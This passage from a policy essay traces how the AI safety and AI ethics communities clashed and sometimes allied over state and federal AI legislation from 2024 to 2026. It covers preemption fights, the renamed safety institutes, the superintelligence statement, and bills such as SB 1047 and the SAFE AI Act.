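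Two other bills reached Newsom at about the same time. SB 7 would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers. The digital-rights organization EFF (2025) supported it in a letter with the Electronic Privacy Information Center, film workers' unions and the National Employment Law Project. AB 1064, also by Bauer-Kahan, would have protected children from harmful chatbot companions. Nearly 70 organizations supported it, more than twice as many as two weeks earlier, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025).

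In 2024, Newsom signed laws on AI's present harms and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. In September 2025, he signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. That October he vetoed SB 7, which would have protected workers, and AB 1064, which would have protected children, although he signed a weaker bill on chatbots. Neither present harms nor catastrophic risk took priority in both years, but the industry lobbied hard each year against the bills that failed. New York passed its own law on catastrophic risk, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

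### The policy reversals of 2025

Both communities lost ground in Washington as soon as President Trump took office. At the Paris AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit, Vice President Vance said that he had not come to talk about AI safety, that AI had to remain free from "ideological bias", and that restricting it would unfairly benefit established companies (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He also said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

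Vance could attack both communities at once partly because people had come to use "AI safety" for the work of both. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes how the phrase first meant preventing a hostile machine from destroying civilization and later also covered companies' efforts to stop chatbots from producing racist or false answers. Elon Musk and others on the right called those efforts "woke" and wanted fewer limits in the name of truth.

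In March 2025, Wired reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers working with the AI Safety Institute, and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias". In July, Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order treated diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that makes models less accurate, and gave historical pictures like Gemini's as an example. Companies that wanted federal contracts now had a reason to avoid visible work on racial bias, even when that work made their products more accurate.

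The safety institutes changed their names as well. Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said in a press release that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and announced a team to study criminal uses of AI, such as making images of child sexual abuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that the institute's work had never centered on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

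The U.S. AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). NIST later removed "safety" from the name of its research consortium too.

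These changes hurt AI ethics more than AI safety. Governments still wanted to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, so much of AI safety's work could continue as national security, while work on bias could not. Safety researchers now shared an opponent with AI ethics researchers, which gave them a reason to resist the new policy together, but they could keep their access to officials by saying little about discrimination.

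### The fight over preemption

Federal preemption of state AI laws threatened both camps more equally. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure states instead. Justen attributes the push to David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and his allies. Steve Bannon, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed preemption, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the left.

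The moratorium's supporters tried to split the opposition with exemptions. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, negotiated a version with Senator Ted Cruz that would have lasted five years and exempted some laws protecting both groups. Child-safety advocates objected that the exemptions were too weak, and Blackburn abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

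That margin makes the coalition look stronger than it was. Cruz voted for removal once his side was clearly going to lose, so not all 99 senators supported state regulation. But the coalition had held together when its opponents offered concessions to some of its members.

The alliance held again in November, when supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defense bill and more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against it, according to Justen. In December, Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose rules the government considered burdensome. Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable". A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depends largely on the courts.

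The order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination for criticism, but it also said that any federal proposal should leave state child-safety laws alone. Child-safety groups therefore had less reason to keep fighting, while civil rights groups had more. Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026 would have divided the coalition differently, by sparing state laws on discrimination and child safety but overriding some on catastrophic risk. By December 2026, none of the three main proposals in Congress would have overridden stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

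### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute sought this unlikely coalition's support for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that development could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Prince Harry and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI.

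The statement addressed some objections to the 2023 extinction statement. It proposed a policy, gave the public a say, and mentioned lost jobs and civil liberties as well as extinction. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker were not among the prominent signatories, and their earlier statements suggest why. None of them considers superintelligence a realistic prospect, and Gebru and Bender already distrusted the institute in 2023. Signing would lend support to the companies' claim that they can build superintelligence, and the ban would not affect hiring software or police surveillance.

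### The slowdown calls of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter showed that many employees were willing to organize, as Whittaker had urged in 2023, but they asked the government for a way to slow future research instead of refusing harmful work themselves.

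In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown too, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk backed him. This changed the alliances of 2024, when OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, so people who feared the companies' power and people who feared their products could both support it. Now the companies' leaders were asking for limits, and critics such as Gebru saw this as an attempt to escape existing law. The Associated Press reported that a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

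The leaders' support helped the AI safety side by making a slowdown look practical, but it also made it harder to persuade anyone whose main complaint was about those leaders.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. These are all present concerns. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concluded that AI had decided few races beyond some local contests and ballot measures, and that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly while pro-safety groups had done well.

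The pro-safety groups' election record doesn't show that voters wanted limits on superintelligence, especially since Democrats were winning anyway that year. A representative who won by promising lower electricity bills may be willing to vote for tests of dangerous models, but will need persuading. The election gives AI safety more potential allies in Congress, many of whom care most about subjects that AI ethics and labor groups know better.

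### What two bills offer each community

The new Congress will have several AI bills to consider. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The most restrictive bill, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

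The table compares the SAFE AI Act with SB 1047. The last two columns are judgments about what each community would gain.

| Bill | Provision | For AI safety | For AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Tests for catastrophic abilities and a way to shut models down | The main purpose | Little |
| SB 1047 | Protection for whistleblowers | Employees can report dangerous models | Some protection for workers who challenge their employer |
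| SB 1047 | A public computing cluster | More independent safety research | Less dependence on large companies |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Earlier warning of dangerous abilities | Useful if they also examine present harms |
| SAFE AI Act | Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | A reason to keep agents under control | A way for injured people to get compensation |
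| SAFE AI Act | Power to limit how fast capabilities grow | A way to slow a dangerous race | Little |
| SAFE AI Act | No override of stronger state laws | Keeps laws such as SB 53 | Keeps state laws on discrimination and privacy |

Liability is the most promising common ground, because a court can compensate the victim of a break-in without deciding whether the AI agent responsible is an early sign of catastrophe. Liability would do less for someone rejected by hiring software, since the software may have worked as its owner intended. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, a serious drawback for anyone who expects dangerous systems within two or three years.

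### Whether the groups work together

Supporting the same bill takes much less cooperation than writing one, and SB 1047 involved some of both. Its three sponsors worked together on the bill, and Bauer-Kahan helped change its text. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Newsom separately, which they could have done without speaking to an AI safety group.

The joint letters for SB 7 and SB 53 are evidence of closer coordination, because someone had to draft a text that every signatory would accept. But the known signatories of the SB 7 letter are mostly labor, privacy and digital-rights groups, which had worked together before AI safety became prominent. Justen writes that the senators and activists who fought preemption "found themselves" on the same side, which sounds more like shared interests than a joint campaign. Labor, child-safety and civil rights groups therefore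 seem to support many of the same measures as AI safety groups, but it is harder to establish that they all coordinate regularly.

The divide has narrowed in politics. SB 1047 had almost no support from labor or women's groups at first, but gained a good deal of it over time. Sanders, who had focused for decades on wages and health care, now wants to ban superintelligence. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs argued in September 2026 that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is one of them.

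The best-known AI ethics researchers have changed their positions much less. Bender and Alex Hanna criticized Sanders in May for taking existential risk seriously, and Gebru renewed the distraction argument in the fall. Nobody has surveyed AI ethics researchers about these alliances, so these critics may not represent the field. The timing of the renewed quarrel fits the incentives, though. The coalition held while companies and the White House were trying to block regulation, and the old suspicions returned when company leaders began asking to be regulated.

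### What conservative and religious allies add and cost

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but a bill will still need Republican support, because it can become law only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Conservatives such as Hawley and Bannon can also tell Republican voters that AI companies threaten their jobs and children, which those voters might not accept from a university researcher. Religious leaders can reach people who follow neither politics nor technology. Their language of human dignity also suits both the ethics and safety communities, since it applies to a worker fired by software and to a society that machines might control.

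Working with conservatives can mean leaving some protections out of a bill. Many conservatives regard measures against racial bias as "woke", so a safety bill that requires audits of models for discrimination could lose the Republican votes it needs. Removing the requirement might allow the bill to pass, but it would also confirm AI ethics researchers' fear that safety groups will trade away other people's protection. Some of these researchers would refuse to work with Steve Bannon in any case, because his movement supports the immigration crackdown for which the government uses AI surveillance.

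Even child safety, which looks like the easiest cause to share, can conflict with privacy and free speech. In October 2025, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. To enforce such a ban, companies would have to check the age of every user, including adults. EFF, which supported the unions on SB 7, opposes mandatory age checks because they make people hand over identity documents or other personal data to speak and read online.
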